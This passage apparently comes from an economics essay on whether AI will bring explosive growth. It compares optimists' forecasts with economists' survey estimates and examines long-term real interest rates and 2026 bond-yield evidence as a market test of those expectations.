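The best-known forecast on the other side comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says that AI could raise growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. He treats these figures as rough possibilities and says, in a remark that e15's *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko* quotes in Czech, that there is no scientific way to calculate them. Moll and Imas cite bolder claims from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* mentions growth of 30 percent or more within the decade, and from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who tells people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

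Moll and Imas suspect that people at AI companies extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. That may explain the insiders' optimism, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and some models support their view. In the default simulation of Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. These results depend on how much the remaining tasks limit the gains from automation.

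Optimists also argue that the years it takes to build chip factories need not hold back growth much. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that these factories are a small part of the equipment a fast-growing economy would need. Firms could also offset long delays by building more of them at once. But this argument applies less to the next 10 to 15 years, because today's industries would first have to reorganise.

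The optimists' case is weaker on physical work. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* points out that optimists expect human-level AI to solve robotics by multiplying the brainpower devoted to it. More brainpower will help less if progress in robotics depends mainly on testing machines in the real world.

The case that AI will soon be capable enough has become stronger. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its forecasts. Every forecaster in the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down by a lot. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts are about AI's capabilities rather than economic growth.

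### Two different disagreements

People who disagree about growth may disagree about when AI can do the work or about what the economy does once it can, and the survey lets us compare how much each matters. The economists give rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance and expect 3.5 percent growth if it happens. If 2.5 percent is roughly their average over all scenarios, they expect about 2.3 percent in the others. Raising the probability of rapid progress to 65 percent, the top of the AI Futures Project's range for its own, somewhat different milestone, would lift expected growth only to 3.1 percent. Keeping the probability at 14 percent but assuming that rapid progress brings growth at Amodei's rate, say 12.5 percent, would lift it to 3.8 percent. Changing both would lift it to 8.9 percent.

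The calculation is rough because it treats medians as averages, but the survey's own analysis agrees with it. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI. Moll and Imas likewise share Amodei's optimism about the technology but disagree with him about its economic effects.

So even dramatic news of more capable AI should change many economists' growth forecasts only slightly. The capital share is relevant to the second disagreement because it could show whether machines are replacing workers on a large scale, but only after much of the replacement has happened.

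### The interest-rate test

Bond prices might show sooner whether explosive growth is near, because investors lose money if they misjudge the next few decades. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose watching long-term real interest rates, the rates lenders earn above inflation. They argue that people save less if they expect explosive growth or human extinction. Those who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that income now, and savings are useless to people who don't survive. Lower saving leaves less money to lend, so interest rates rise.

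A standard version of the theory gives

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + c × growth of consumption per person

Here c measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If c is 1, someone with twice the income values an extra dollar half as much. With impatience at 1 percent and no risk of extinction, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of about 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives about 31 percent.

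A 30-year bond reflects the whole period up to its repayment. Suppose investors expect growth of 2 percent for 20 years, followed by some chance that it jumps to 30 percent for the last ten. In the same theory, a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years would yield:

| Chance of explosive growth in 20 years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
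| 100% | 11.7% |

A small probability of explosive growth hardly affects a bond's yield, because investors value the bond mostly for the futures in which they would still need the money. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely, though they may still give it a small chance.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Because these periods overlap, the graphs contain far fewer independent observations than points. Chow and colleagues therefore also compared changes in forecasters' growth expectations with changes in yields, used patents as a source of unexpected good news about growth, and estimated real interest rates for 89 countries using inflation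 forecasts. All three results were also consistent with a positive link between growth and real rates. None of this evidence covers growth anywhere near 30 percent.

They prefer bonds to shares because AI could move share prices either way. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today, and a risk of extinction lowers share prices.

Chow and colleagues first proposed the test in an online essay, when real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

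### Real rates have risen

Real interest rates are no longer low. On 23 November 2026, 10-year American inflation-linked bonds yielded 2.78 percent above inflation and 30-year bonds yielded 3.19 percent, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German site aktiencheck.de. The 10-year yield had risen by about one percentage point in a year. At an auction in August, the 30-year yield was 2.973 percent, the highest at any such auction since 2001, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

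Growth expectations are only one possible reason. The Federal Reserve is fighting inflation of 3.8 percent, and *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), from the same site, reports that markets expect it to raise rates again in December. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) finds large jumps in real yields after the "Liberation Day" tariffs and the start of the war with Iran. Analysts in Reuters' *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate* (2026) point to government borrowing and to heavy borrowing by technology companies for data centres.

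That last explanation complicates the test, because AI investment pushes up interest rates by raising the demand for loans today, even if the data centres never transform the economy and investors are later disappointed. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that lower investment in housing has so far offset the effect of data centres.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tried to separate these causes. They studied the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its changes in the three days around each important piece of news. The rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around releases of major AI models. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise and news from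 the Federal Reserve explained none, and they call the rest a puzzle.

If the interest-rate test works as its inventors suggest, the fall in rates after AI releases means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or catastrophe, perhaps because each model was less impressive than they had hoped or feared. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that this fully explains the fall. It would also fit the view of Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, that AI lowers production costs and so lets the Fed keep interest rates lower without causing inflation.

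The pattern also depends on which releases are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields move one way after releases of open models, which anyone can download, and the opposite way after releases of closed models. The total effect across both kinds is close to zero. We therefore can't yet infer from event studies like these what investors believe about AI and growth.

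### Objections to the theory

Treating growth as a single quantity is also a problem, as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out. If growth meant only more of the same cars and clothes, an extra dollar would be worth little to a rich person in 2050. But if it brought a treatment that added decades of healthy life, people might save more now to afford it. Interest rates could then stay modest even if everyone expected explosive growth.

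A different complication would make the test more sensitive. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that people who are wealthy when transformative AI arrives will control more of the automated labour, so everyone competes to own capital beforehand. In the model, people accept low returns on capital itself because of this later advantage, but one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent. Rates haven't risen like that, so investors either don't expect such AI soon or don't expect wealth to give them this advantage.

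Markets could also be wrong. An investor who foresaw explosive growth in 2045 could bet on higher rates, but might wait many years for other investors to agree. An investor who foresaw extinction could never collect. Too few investors might make such bets to correct a mistaken price.

### What could move before the capital share

Forecasts of AI capabilities have already changed, but they bear on only one of the two disagreements. Capital's share has risen, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI. It would be a bigger change if economists raised the growth they expect in the rapid scenario from 3.5 percent towards 10 percent, especially if they did so after seeing companies replace workers faster than expected.

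The 30-year real rate could respond two decades before explosive growth began, when capital's share might still be near 40 percent. The Stanford tracker follows the ten-year rate, which would not reflect explosive growth expected after 2036. The gap between the two rates may be more informative than either alone, because current inflation and Federal Reserve policy also affect the ten-year rate. In the example above, an even chance of explosive growth in 20 years would raise the 30-year rate about two points above the ten-year rate. The actual gap is 0.4 points, and lenders usually want some extra return on longer loans even when they don't expect explosive growth.
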